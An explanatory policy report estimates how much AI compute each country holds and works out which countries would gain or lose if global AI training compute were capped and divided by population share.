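# Winners and losers if AI training compute were divided by population

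## The rule and the terms needed to apply it

The United States holds about 72% of the world's computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). If the world capped AI training and gave each country a share equal to its share of world population, the United States would be entitled to about 4%.

The rule is hypothetical, and no government appears to have proposed it. It combines two existing ideas. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI have drafted treaties that limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. Climate negotiators have argued for much longer over whether a country's right to emit greenhouse gases should be based on its population. The combined rule would give some countries the right to train far more AI than they can now and take most of that right away from others. The 72% is an estimate from customs and production records in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026)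 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The same source puts China at about 10%.

### Compute, training and inference

Researchers call the computing power behind AI "compute". They measure it either as a stock, by counting chips, or as a flow, by counting the calculations those chips do in a year. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of an AI system. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm without taking it from anyone else, but chips are physical objects that a government can keep from a buyer. They sit by the thousand in large data centres that draw a lot of power, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making them. Their output is also easy to measure, which matters for any rule that hands out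 fixed shares. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development across and within countries as one possible use of compute policy, though they disagree about which uses, if any, would be desirable.

Training builds or improves a model by using chips to process a very large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model for users, such as when it answers a question or writes code. The rule caps only training, so a country over its limit could keep its existing models in service but could not go on building new ones at the same pace. AI chips can generally do both jobs, so somebody would have to check which one they were doing.

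### From chips to operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros).

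Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean much, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 989 trillion FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (2026), the estimated 147,645 older A100 chips that Nvidia sold in the first quarter of 2022 count as 46,554 H100-equivalents, a little under a third of an H100 each. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, so a raw chip count would overstate China's holding.

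Going from a stock of chips to a year's calculations takes one more step. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed, and in practice it falls well short of that. Suppose it achieves 40%. (Scher and colleagues use 50% in one of their own examples and call it "realistic but optimistic".) A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip does roughly

10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

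In May 2026 Josh You, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, put the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents. At the same rate of use those chips do

20,000,000 × 1.25 × 10^22 = 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP a year,

and if 30% of that goes to training, training takes 7.5 × 10^28.

The 30% is an assumption, and the 20 million is only an illustration. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the January 2026 figure as 15 million. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so any fixed total is out of date within months. But a country with 4.2% of the world's people gets 4.2% of the cap whether the stock is 20 million chips or 50 million.

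### The formula

With a cap stated in FLOP a year, the rule fits on one line:

entitlement = total cap × national population ÷ world population

Training takes 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP in the illustration. If the cap equals that amount, the United States, with about 4.2% of the world's people, may use 3.15 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Divided among roughly 8.2 billion people, the cap is about 9 × 10^18 FLOP per person, which a single H100 would perform in a little over six hours.

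Two measures show where a country stands. The gap is its entitlement minus its holding, in percentage points. A negative gap marks a losing country, such as the United States, whose gap is 4.2 − 72, or −67.8. China has about 17% of the world's people and 10% of the compute, so its gap is +7. The ratio is the holding divided by the entitlement, which is about 17 for the United States and 0.6 for China. Both measures are needed because a small, rich country with many data centres could have a modest gap but a very large ratio.

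The ratio can also be used to calculate how large a cap would have to be for a losing country to stop losing. If the United States trains in proportion to its holding, the world cap would need to be about 17 times present training for the American entitlement to cover the training American data centres already do. That is around 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP, or five times all the computation the 20 million chips could do in a year, including inference.

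Both measures share a weakness, because they compare a share of all AI chips with a share of training alone. The comparison is fair only if countries devote similar fractions of their chips to training. American data centres may devote more than average, in which case −67.8 understates the loss. They also serve users all over the world, which reduces the fraction available for training and has the opposite effect on the estimate.

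The idea of equal shares per head comes from the debate over emission rights, where advocates have long argued that every person has the same claim on the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. The argument does not fully apply to AI because chips, unlike the atmosphere, were built by companies. A defender of the rule would need another basis for the equal claim, perhaps the risks that training imposes on everyone.

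### Why the rule needs a total cap

A total cap limits all covered training in the world over a year, which gives countries a quantity to share out. Most published proposals contain no such quantity because they set a per-run ceiling, which limits the size of any single training run for every developer but does not limit the total amount of training.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft treaty of this kind, uses "cap" to mean a ceiling on each AI system and "global" to mean that the ban applies worldwide. States would ban any system above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and review the thresholds at yearly conferences. Other drafts would allow one shared project to exceed the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes Bilge's plan for a joint laboratory that would develop models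 above 10^23 FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil's plan for a multinational consortium that would do so above 10^24. Neither arrangement gives countries separate shares of training.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed of these texts. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks, until it can be done safely. It sorts training by size:

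| Size of the run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from carve-outs for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval or monitoring |

A tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models, since many of them took more than 10^24 FLOP to build and have public weights. In the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve a run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The bottom band is meant for hobbyists and small laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s must sit in a declared facility open to inspection. People could keep using existing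 models.

None of this limits a country's total training compute. The 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP in the illustration would be enough for 75,000 runs of exactly 10^24 FLOP each, and a country with 72% of the chips could do 54,000 of them if the inspectors agreed. A low ceiling would probably reduce total training too, because developers want a few very large runs far more than thousands of middling ones. But whoever owned or rented the chips would still do whatever training remained.

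A total cap, by contrast, does not limit the size of a single run. The American entitlement of 3.15 × 10^27 FLOP is about a twentieth of present American training, yet a developer could use all of it on one run more than 3,000 times larger than Scher and colleagues would allow. A country of about 110,000 people would be entitled to one run of 10^24 FLOP a year, whether or not it had the chips to do it. Dividing training by population addresses fairness between countries, and anyone who also wanted the rule to prevent dangerous models would have to add a per-run ceiling. Total caps do appear in the literature. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, nations limit growth through what Rodriguez and Cox describe as compute cap-and-trade.

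### Choices behind any calculation

A country's holding of compute can be defined by where the chips are located, who owns them or who uses them. The 72% and the 10% refer to location. By ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* (2026). Use differs from ownership because most leading developers rent their compute. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. A data centre in Malaysia that an American company owned and a Chinese company rented would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Unless the text says otherwise, "holding" here refers to location, which is also what a government can most easily inspect.

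The cap must also define the training it covers. Scher and colleagues count any process that optimises a model's weights, including the fine-tuning of an existing model and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The trials are a form of inference, so a narrower definition would leave much of this work outside the cap. Small runs are harder to handle. Sastry and colleagues advise leaving small-scale compute out of regulation, partly to protect privacy. That does little harm under a per-run ceiling, but under a total cap every exempt run is training that no country's entitlement covers, and a developer might be able to split some kinds of work into exempt pieces. The rule must also specify how to count FLOP. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues take the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. Chips do low-precision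 arithmetic faster, so the choice changes how much training an entitlement allows.

The size of the cap does not change anyone's percentage, but it determines how much training that percentage allows. A cap frozen at the present amount of training would become more restrictive each year. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold annually and training kept its 30% share, then after twelve months the cap would allow less than a third of the training that would otherwise take place. Better algorithms counteract this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects progress to continue under a compute limit because of better algorithms and better data. A fixed limit in FLOP therefore allows more capable models over time unless somebody revises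 it. Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research into algorithms as well, which a rule about shares of compute does not attempt.

The population figures need a base year too, and recent estimates will do.

The value of an entitlement depends on whether countries may sell the part they do not use. If sales are banned, an entitlement is worth only what a country can use with the chips it has or can obtain, and the rest lapses. Allowing sales turns each unit of entitlement into a permit with a price, so even a country with no data centres has something to sell.

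## Measuring how much AI compute each country holds

Population figures come from census offices, but nobody keeps an equivalent register of AI chips. Researchers instead use shipments, announcements, company accounts and power connections to infer where the chips are. Estimates from all of these methods give the United States between two-thirds and four-fifths of the world's compute. Estimates for China vary much more in relative terms, from about 5% to 18%, and most other countries have no good figure.

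### Customs and production records

The 72% and 10% used so far come from Epoch AI's database of chip imports. Customs records are informative here because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Taiwan's export records therefore cover most of the world's supply, wherever the designer or buyer is based.

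Both percentages are cumulative and describe where computing power has ended up since 2022. The American share has been higher lately, at 78% for the first half of 2026 according to 何. If the 72% includes that half-year, the share before 2026 must have been lower, at about 68% based on the sales trend set out below. But the same article cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of roughly 75% for the end of 2025. These two estimates from one research group for about the same date differ by about seven points, so the 72% could be off by a few points either way.

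China's share is about 18% by number of chips but 10% by computing power, because so many of its chips are weaker models such as the H20. This can be checked against Epoch AI's separate database of chip sales, which has quarterly estimates for each model from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Suppose China's legal supply consists of Huawei's two Ascend models and the three Nvidia models made to satisfy the export rules (the A800, H800 and H20). From 2022 to late 2025, those five models account for about 3 million of the 20.7 million chips in the database (14%), but 1.1 million of the 18.1 million H100-equivalents (6%). Half of the 3 million are H20s. The B200, which American companies were buying in bulk from Nvidia by 2025, has as much computing power as 17 H20s.

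The conversion is open to argument. Epoch AI rates each chip by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers and cautions that a chip's usefulness depends on the job. Memory and the links between chips also matter, particularly for inference. In November 2026 the group published an index that takes them into account. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. National shares might also differ on such an index, though it would be of little use for a rule that measures training in FLOP.

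Raw trade statistics would be a poor substitute for Epoch AI's sorting of the records, because the customs code for processors covers all processor and controller chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* lists Hong Kong as the largest importer under that code in 2023, followed by China, Singapore and South Korea. Hong Kong is on the list because its traders ship the chips on elsewhere.

Customs records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. The missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest documented case of alleged diversion. That is under 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, too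 little to matter for the US estimate, but about a tenth of China's stock.

### Lists of known clusters

A cluster is a group of chips wired together so that they can work on one job. Epoch AI has compiled a list of clusters from press reports, company statements and official announcements. The list gives each cluster's country, owner, chips, power supply and status. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the listed clusters' combined computing performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, long prominent in scientific supercomputing, had very small shares.

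The list covers perhaps 10–20% of world capacity, and which clusters it includes depends on what has been publicized. A Chinese company using chips it may not be allowed to have has less reason to announce its cluster than an American company raising money. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

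The list omits most American capacity as well, so China's true share could be above or below 15%, depending on which country's capacity is listed less completely. For the list to agree with the customs figures of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, it would have to include Chinese capacity about 1.4 times as completely as American capacity. That is possible, since the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) spread many chips over sites that never make the news. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because China's share has been falling. The list is a small and far from random sample, so it is weaker evidence than the customs records.

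### Ownership records

Company accounts show more clearly who owns the chips. Epoch AI divides its sales estimates among buyers using financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' figures and its own studies of large data centres. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's quarterly series. Google had about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the five.

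The 71% and 72% figures are close only by coincidence. The 71% is the share of compute owned by five companies, some of whose data centres are in Europe and Asia, while the 72% is the share located in the United States. Total American ownership must be higher than 71%, because the five companies do not include xAI, whose two Memphis sites held around 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 by You's estimate. Adding xAI brings the total to about 74%, before counting CoreWeave and other specialist cloud companies.

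Ownership records are nearly useless for measuring how much compute countries other than the United States and China hold. The database lists the big American buyers and China separately and groups everyone else into a remainder of roughly a fifth of the total. That remainder mixes Indian conglomerates, European laboratories and Gulf state companies with smaller American firms.

### Electrical capacity

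Data centres need grid connections, permits and cooling equipment, all of which are hard to hide. The United States had 67% of the world's AI data centre electrical capacity in 2024.

Power is only a rough guide to compute because some chips do more arithmetic per megawatt than others. By the ratings in Epoch AI's sales data, a megawatt of H20s does less than a fifth as much arithmetic as a megawatt of B200s, and a megawatt of Huawei's 910Cs does about half as much as the B200s. Measuring by power therefore favours countries with older or weaker chips, which may be one reason the American figure is lower on this measure than on the others. The conversion from gigawatts to chips also depends on whether the power figure covers the whole building or only the hardware. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equal by You's conversion to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 0.9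 million per gigawatt. The world total that The Decoder reported in January 2026 works out at nearer 1.5 million per gigawatt, probably because it counts only the hardware's power.

Counting data centres is an even worse way to measure AI compute. The Asset's *AI rewires trade* reports 5,427 operational data centres in the United States, 45% of the world's total. But many data centres store files or host websites and do little AI work, and a small server hall counts the same as a campus with half a million chips.

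### Location, ownership and use

Companies in the AI industry often operate outside their home countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the supply chain positions linked to companies headquartered in a country with the positions on its soil. Switzerland has nine positions through its companies and one on its soil, while Vietnam has one and four. According to the report, neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. Chips can likewise be located outside their owner's home country, and renting them out adds a third party, the customer.

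The planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi shows how much the choice of definition can matter. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it. OpenAI is the listed user of one gigawatt, which would count as Emirati by location but American by use.

The estimates for the two largest holders look like this:

| What the share measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
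| Location, computing power since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Location, number of chips | no figure | about 18% |
| Location, known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Location, electrical capacity, 2024 | 67% | no figure |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | at least 74% | just over 5% |
| Ownership with smuggled chips added | no figure | about 9% (range 7–14%) |
| Use | no figure | no figure |

The American share varies by a few percentage points depending on the definition, while China's can double or halve, in large part because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of the AI compute in China would be smuggled.

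The ownership figure of just over 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate for them brings China's share to about 9%, close to the 10% measured by location. The customs method may therefore already count many of the smuggled chips, perhaps because Chinese customs officers record servers that other countries' officers do not. This is a guess, and the dates of the two estimates don't match exactly. Smuggled chips don't add to the world total, because somebody first bought them legally. Any added to China's holding must be subtracted from another country's, and Malaysia is an obvious candidate.

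Chinese companies also rent computing capacity abroad, which American export controls generally permit, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. Neither the ownership figure nor the smuggling estimate includes this rented capacity, so China's share by use must be higher than its share by ownership, but there is no solid estimate of how much higher. Under a rule based on location, training that a Chinese company did in Malaysia would count against Malaysia's entitlement.

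The best evidence on how much compute the United States uses concerns individual companies. You's estimate is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that adding the leading laboratories inside Google and Meta, which are also American, brings the total to somewhat under half. Nobody has broken down the rest by country, and it includes recommendation systems for advertising and video, smaller developers, and businesses of every nationality renting from American clouds.

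### The world total

Published totals for the world's AI compute range from 12 million H100-equivalents to an implied 44 million, mostly because they are for different dates and count different things.

You's May 2026 figure of 20 million is an estimate of chips sold by the end of 2025. Chips take time to reach a data centre and start running. You estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of the year if this takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A total of about 17 million for the same date falls between the number sold and the number running. It is also close to the sum of Epoch AI's sales rows, which is 16.5 million through September 2025 and 18.1 million with the part of the fourth quarter that the group had recorded by late January. The 15 million in the Decoder's January report is a minimum from the same database.

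The higher number comes from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026). Liang reports that in July 2026, more than 60 very large AI data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a world total of about 44 million. But some of those sites were still under construction, so part of the 12 million may not have existed yet.

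Chip sales allow a rough check. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that trend continued from the 3.9 million H100-equivalents sold in the third quarter of 2025, cumulative sales would reach about 34 million by the end of June 2026. That is well short of 44 million, and the working stock would be smaller still. The figures are consistent if about a quarter of the 12 million was unfinished and Liang's percentage refers to the rest. If chips take three months to go into use, the unfinished part would have to be larger, perhaps 40%.

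| Date | H100-equivalents | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2025 | 16.5 million | Sold |
| End of 2025 | 12–16 million | Working, depending on the delay |
| End of 2025 | about 20 million | Sold |
| End of June 2026 | about 34 million | Sold, projected from the trend |
| July 2026 | 44 million | Implied by Liang's percentage, probably too high |
| Early December 2026 | about 50 million | Sold, projected from the trend |

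One later data point supports the projection. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of these chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The sales database lists about 800,000 for the third quarter of 2025, so Google's supply grew 2.5-fold, in line with the trend for the whole market. The best current estimate is therefore around 50 million H100-equivalents sold, with perhaps 40 million of them working. For simplicity, the worked examples still use 20 million. Multiplying every quantity of chips or FLOP by 2.5 gives the results for the newer total.

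### Countries other than the United States and China

Epoch AI's import database breaks down the world's compute by country, but its public summaries, including the one by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, give only the American and Chinese shares. The remaining 18%, or 3.6 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, is divided among the European Union, Japan, India, the Gulf states, South-East Asia, Africa, Britain, Canada, South Korea and everyone else. Any estimate for one of these countries must therefore be below 3.6 million.

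The May 2025 list of clusters gives a second, tighter limit for the **European Union** and **Japan**, because all countries outside the United States and China shared about 10% of the performance listed. The list is a poor sample, but it covers the publicly funded supercomputers that Europe and Japan tend to announce, so it seems unlikely to miss most of what they have. The EU probably holds a single-digit percentage of AI compute, and Japan's share is smaller. Neither estimate is precise enough to quote to a decimal place.

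**Malaysia** has the best trade data of the group. Notebookcheck reports that it imported $6.45 billion worth of AI chips in the first four months of 2025, a third more than in the whole of 2024. At the chip prices in Epoch AI's database, that would buy between about 260,000 H100-equivalents (if all the chips were H100s) and 440,000 (if all were B200s), or 1–2% of the world's stock at the end of the year. Some of the chips may not have stayed in Malaysia. One cloud company with data centres there imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. The import figure is therefore an uncertain upper estimate of what Malaysia acquired in those months.

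**Singapore's** compute is harder to measure, and there is no reliable figure for how many chips stay in the country. Singapore is one of the largest importers of processors and also a large exporter, with 7% of world trade in AI-related goods according to The Asset. Nvidia now reports revenue by the customer's billing address, so chips invoiced in Singapore may never be shipped there.

**India** has one very large project on the cluster list, a one-gigawatt site that Reliance Industries plans at Jamnagar in Gujarat. It is estimated to have 450,000 chips, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents, in 2027. If the full site existed today, it would hold about 2% of the chips sold worldwide. This figure can't be used to measure how much compute India holds now, and no other figure is much better.

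**Sub-Saharan Africa** has no reliable figure either. Assuming that it holds almost no compute makes little difference to this comparison. The region has about 16% of the world's people, so its share by population would be many times larger than its current share, whether that is 0.1% or 1%.

The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans in the group, and those plans have led to the biggest mistake in the field.

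### How the Emirates came to hold more than the world

A popular 2025 ranking lists the United Arab Emirates as having 23 million H100-equivalents. That is more than all the AI chips sold worldwide up to that time, and more than six times the upper bound on the combined total for every country outside the United States and China.

The error almost certainly comes from the cluster list, which includes planned sites as well as working ones. Epoch AI's two largest Emirati entries are both marked "planned". One is the full five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due for completion in 2030, with an estimated 20 million H100-equivalents. The other is a one-gigawatt phase of the same campus, due around 2029, with 2.5 million. Together they account for 22.5 million, which leaves half a million for the smaller entries.

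Adding the one-gigawatt phase to the five-gigawatt campus is wrong even as a forecast, because the notes describe the phase as part of the campus, so the sum appears to count the same buildings twice. The 20 million figure is an estimate, which its compilers call very rough, based on the planned power supply and the year of completion rather than on chip orders. It implies 4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, more than four times the figure for OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. Chips may well improve that much by 2030, but a ranking of present holdings should not include future improvements.

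The same mistake would inflate other countries' totals. Planned entries alone would give Saudi Arabia about 7.1 million H100-equivalents, South Korea 5.1 million and France 2.4 million. The Saudi state company Humain accounts for 1.5 million of the Saudi total, yet the first phase of its project is a machine with 18,000 chips, equivalent to perhaps 45,000 H100s. The plans also vary in credibility. The list includes a rumoured Meta campus in the United States, marked as unlikely, that would be as large as the Abu Dhabi one.

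A ranking that counts planned capacity would disadvantage China most. The Federal Reserve leaves China out of its chart of planned capacity because so little information about Chinese projects is public. Such a ranking would therefore place countries that publicize their plans above China, even though China already has more working chips than any of them.

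## Comparing each country's holding with its population share

Population shares are much easier to establish than holdings. The current edition of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, published in 2024, projects a world population of 8.30 billion for July 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). In Worldometer's figures for the same year, India has 17.8% of the total, China 17.0% and the United States 4.2%, which is consistent with the round numbers used so far. Projections can be wrong, particularly for countries that have not held a census in years, but a 10% error in Nigeria's population would change its entitlement by only 0.3 percentage points. For many countries, the uncertainty about compute holdings is larger than that.

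### The sums for the United States, India and sub-Saharan Africa

The United States holds 72% of the illustrative world stock:

20,000,000 × 0.72 = 14.4 million H100-equivalents

It has 349 million people, so that is one H100-equivalent for every 24 of them. If the rule divided the whole stock by population, the American share would be

20,000,000 × 0.042 = 0.84 million,

or one for every 415 people. The United States would lose 94% of what it has. Since the rule covers only training, which takes 30% of the stock in the illustration, the amounts actually at stake are smaller. American data centres now train with the equivalent of 4.3 million chips and would be allowed 0.25 million. The percentage lost is the same.

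India, with 17.8% of the world's people, would get 3.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill the one-gigawatt site planned at Jamnagar more than three times. Sub-Saharan Africa, with 16%, would get 3.2 million. Every country would get one H100-equivalent for every 415 people, which is the world population of 8.3 billion divided by the stock of 20 million.

We can only guess how far sub-Saharan Africa is from that level by looking at other kinds of computing. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, puts the region's share of the world's co-location capacity (the power supply of data centres that rent out space for customers' servers) at 1%. If the region also had 1% of AI compute, it would hold 200,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 6,600 people. This is probably an overestimate, because the United States has nearly 40% of co-location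 capacity but 72% of AI compute, so most other countries must have a smaller share of AI chips than of ordinary data centres.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would make the entitlement one H100-equivalent for every 485 people. With the 50 million probably sold by now, it would be one for every 166.

### The results by country

The table below applies the same subtraction and division to fourteen countries and regions. An asterisk marks a weak figure. Where there is no usable estimate of a country's holding, its population share still gives the break-even point. Pakistan, for example, would lose only if it held more than 3.1% of the world's AI compute, and nothing suggests that it does.

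| | Population share | Holding | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 72% | −67.8 | 17 |
| China | 17.0% | about 10% | +7.0 | 0.6 |
| India | 17.8% | under 5%* | at least +12.8 | under 0.3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 16% | 1% or less* | at least +15 | under 0.1 |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | under 1%* | at least +1.9 | under 0.4 |
| Ethiopia | 1.7% | under 1%* | at least +0.7 | under 0.6 |
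| Indonesia | 3.5% | no figure | up to +3.5* | probably under 1 |
| Pakistan | 3.1% | no figure | up to +3.1* | probably under 1 |
| Brazil | 2.6% | no figure | up to +2.6* | probably under 1 |
| European Union | 5.4% | 5% or less* | at least +0.4 | 0.9 or less |
| Japan | 1.5% | no figure | near zero, sign unknown | unknown |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.14% | no figure | probably negative* | probably well over 1 |
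| Malaysia | 0.44% | 1–2%* | −0.6 to −1.6 | 2 to 5 |
| Singapore | 0.07% | no figure | probably negative* | probably well over 1 |

India's upper limit is the 5% of co-location capacity held in June 2025 by all the countries the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, including India. India could exceed 5% of AI compute only if it had more AI chips relative to ordinary data centres than the rest of the world. The limits for Nigeria and Ethiopia are the figure for their whole region, so their true gaps are probably close to their full population shares.

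The estimate for the European Union starts from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI. *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. That may be too high, because its own list of European sites reaches only about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. World capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and is growing about 2.2-fold annually, so it would reach about 66 gigawatts by the end of the year, and Europe's share would be about 3%.

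Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, give another reason to doubt the 5%. They find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Five per cent of the chips sold worldwide by mid-2026 would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.4 million planned for Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre. So either Europe has a lot of unreported AI capacity, or its share is below 5%. The forecast also counts Norway and Britain in Europe, so the EU's share must be lower still. The EU therefore seems likely to gain a little, perhaps two percentage points.

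### How much would change hands

Holdings and population shares each add up to 100%, so the gaps between them add up to zero. The sum of the positive gaps is the share of world compute that would change hands. Economists call this sum the Hoover index and use it to measure how much income would have to move to make everyone's income equal.

The simplest version treats everyone outside the United States and China as one group, with 78.8% of the people and 18% of the compute:

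(17.0 − 10) + (78.8 − 18) = 7.0 + 60.8 = 67.8

This equals the American loss because the United States is the only loser in the sum. It is also the minimum, because the group contains countries such as Malaysia that would lose as well, and their losses would add to other countries' gains. In the most extreme case, the entire 18% would be in places with almost no people, and the total would be 67.8 + 18 = 85.8. The true figure is therefore between 68 and 86 points of every 100. The low seventies look most likely, because the small host countries discussed below seem to exceed their entitlements by only a few points combined.

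The division would reallocate permission to train and leave the chips where they are. India, sub-Saharan Africa and China would together receive at least 35 percentage points, about half the total. Eight other large countries (Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Bangladesh, Russia, Mexico, Egypt and the Philippines) have 17.5% of the world's people and would receive somewhat less than that, because whatever they already hold counts toward their share. Dozens of smaller gainers would share the rest.

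### Winners and losers behind the totals

China has the second-largest holding in the world but would still gain if compute were divided by population. It has one H100-equivalent for every 700 people, compared with a world average of one for every 415.

Small countries that host many data centres have the opposite problem. The Emirates have fewer than 12 million people, so their share of the illustrative stock would be about 28,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025, these would need 31 megawatts. Singapore's 14,000 would need 16 megawatts, about a third of a percent of the power planned for the campus in Abu Dhabi. There is no reliable count of working AI chips in either country, but either could easily hold more than its share.

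Malaysia's case is stronger because its imports are on record. Its share would be about 88,000 H100-equivalents, and on the lower estimate it imported 260,000 in the first four months of 2025. Juniewicz found a discrepancy of 180,000 between Malaysian and Chinese trade records over two years. Even if that many of the 260,000 went on to China, the remaining 80,000 would nearly equal Malaysia's share, without counting imports from other months.

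A gap of one percentage point is small beside the American loss, but for Malaysia it would mean giving up half or more of its training capacity. According to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), Malaysia also faces tighter American limits on advanced chips, as do Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, because Chinese firms have been using data centres in these countries to get around export controls.

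Europe as a whole is near balance, but there is a similar split within it. Europe 2031 finds that most European AI compute is now in the Nordic countries, which have about 28 million people, or 0.34% of the world's population. If they hold just over half of a European share of 3–5%, they have between four and seven times their entitlement. Sweden, Finland and Denmark would then lose compute, while most other EU members would gain it. The results would therefore depend a good deal on whether the treaty gave the EU a single entitlement or gave each of its 27 members its own.

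Italy would probably gain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name it, along with South Korea and Australia, as an American ally with no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips. By population, Italy would be entitled to about 140,000 H100-equivalents, South Korea to 125,000 and Australia to 65,000. Each certainly has some AI chips in universities and ordinary commercial data centres, but it would lose compute only if it had many chips in unreported places. The rule moves compute from places with many data centres to places with many people, which does not always mean from rich countries to poor ones, because some rich countries have few AI data centres.

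Sub-Saharan Africa's 3.2 million H100-equivalents would go to more than 45 governments. Nigeria would receive about 580,000, Ethiopia 335,000 and the Democratic Republic of Congo 280,000. Those three have more than a third of the region's people, and the other states would average about 45,000 each. A country of 2.5 million people would get 6,000.

With the cap at 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, the country of 2.5 million people could do about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training a year, enough for seven models like DeepSeek-V3. Nigeria could do 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about 70% of the American entitlement. But no African country alone would match India or China, and a single African project on that scale would require dozens of governments to pool their shares.

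### Which results survive a change of measure

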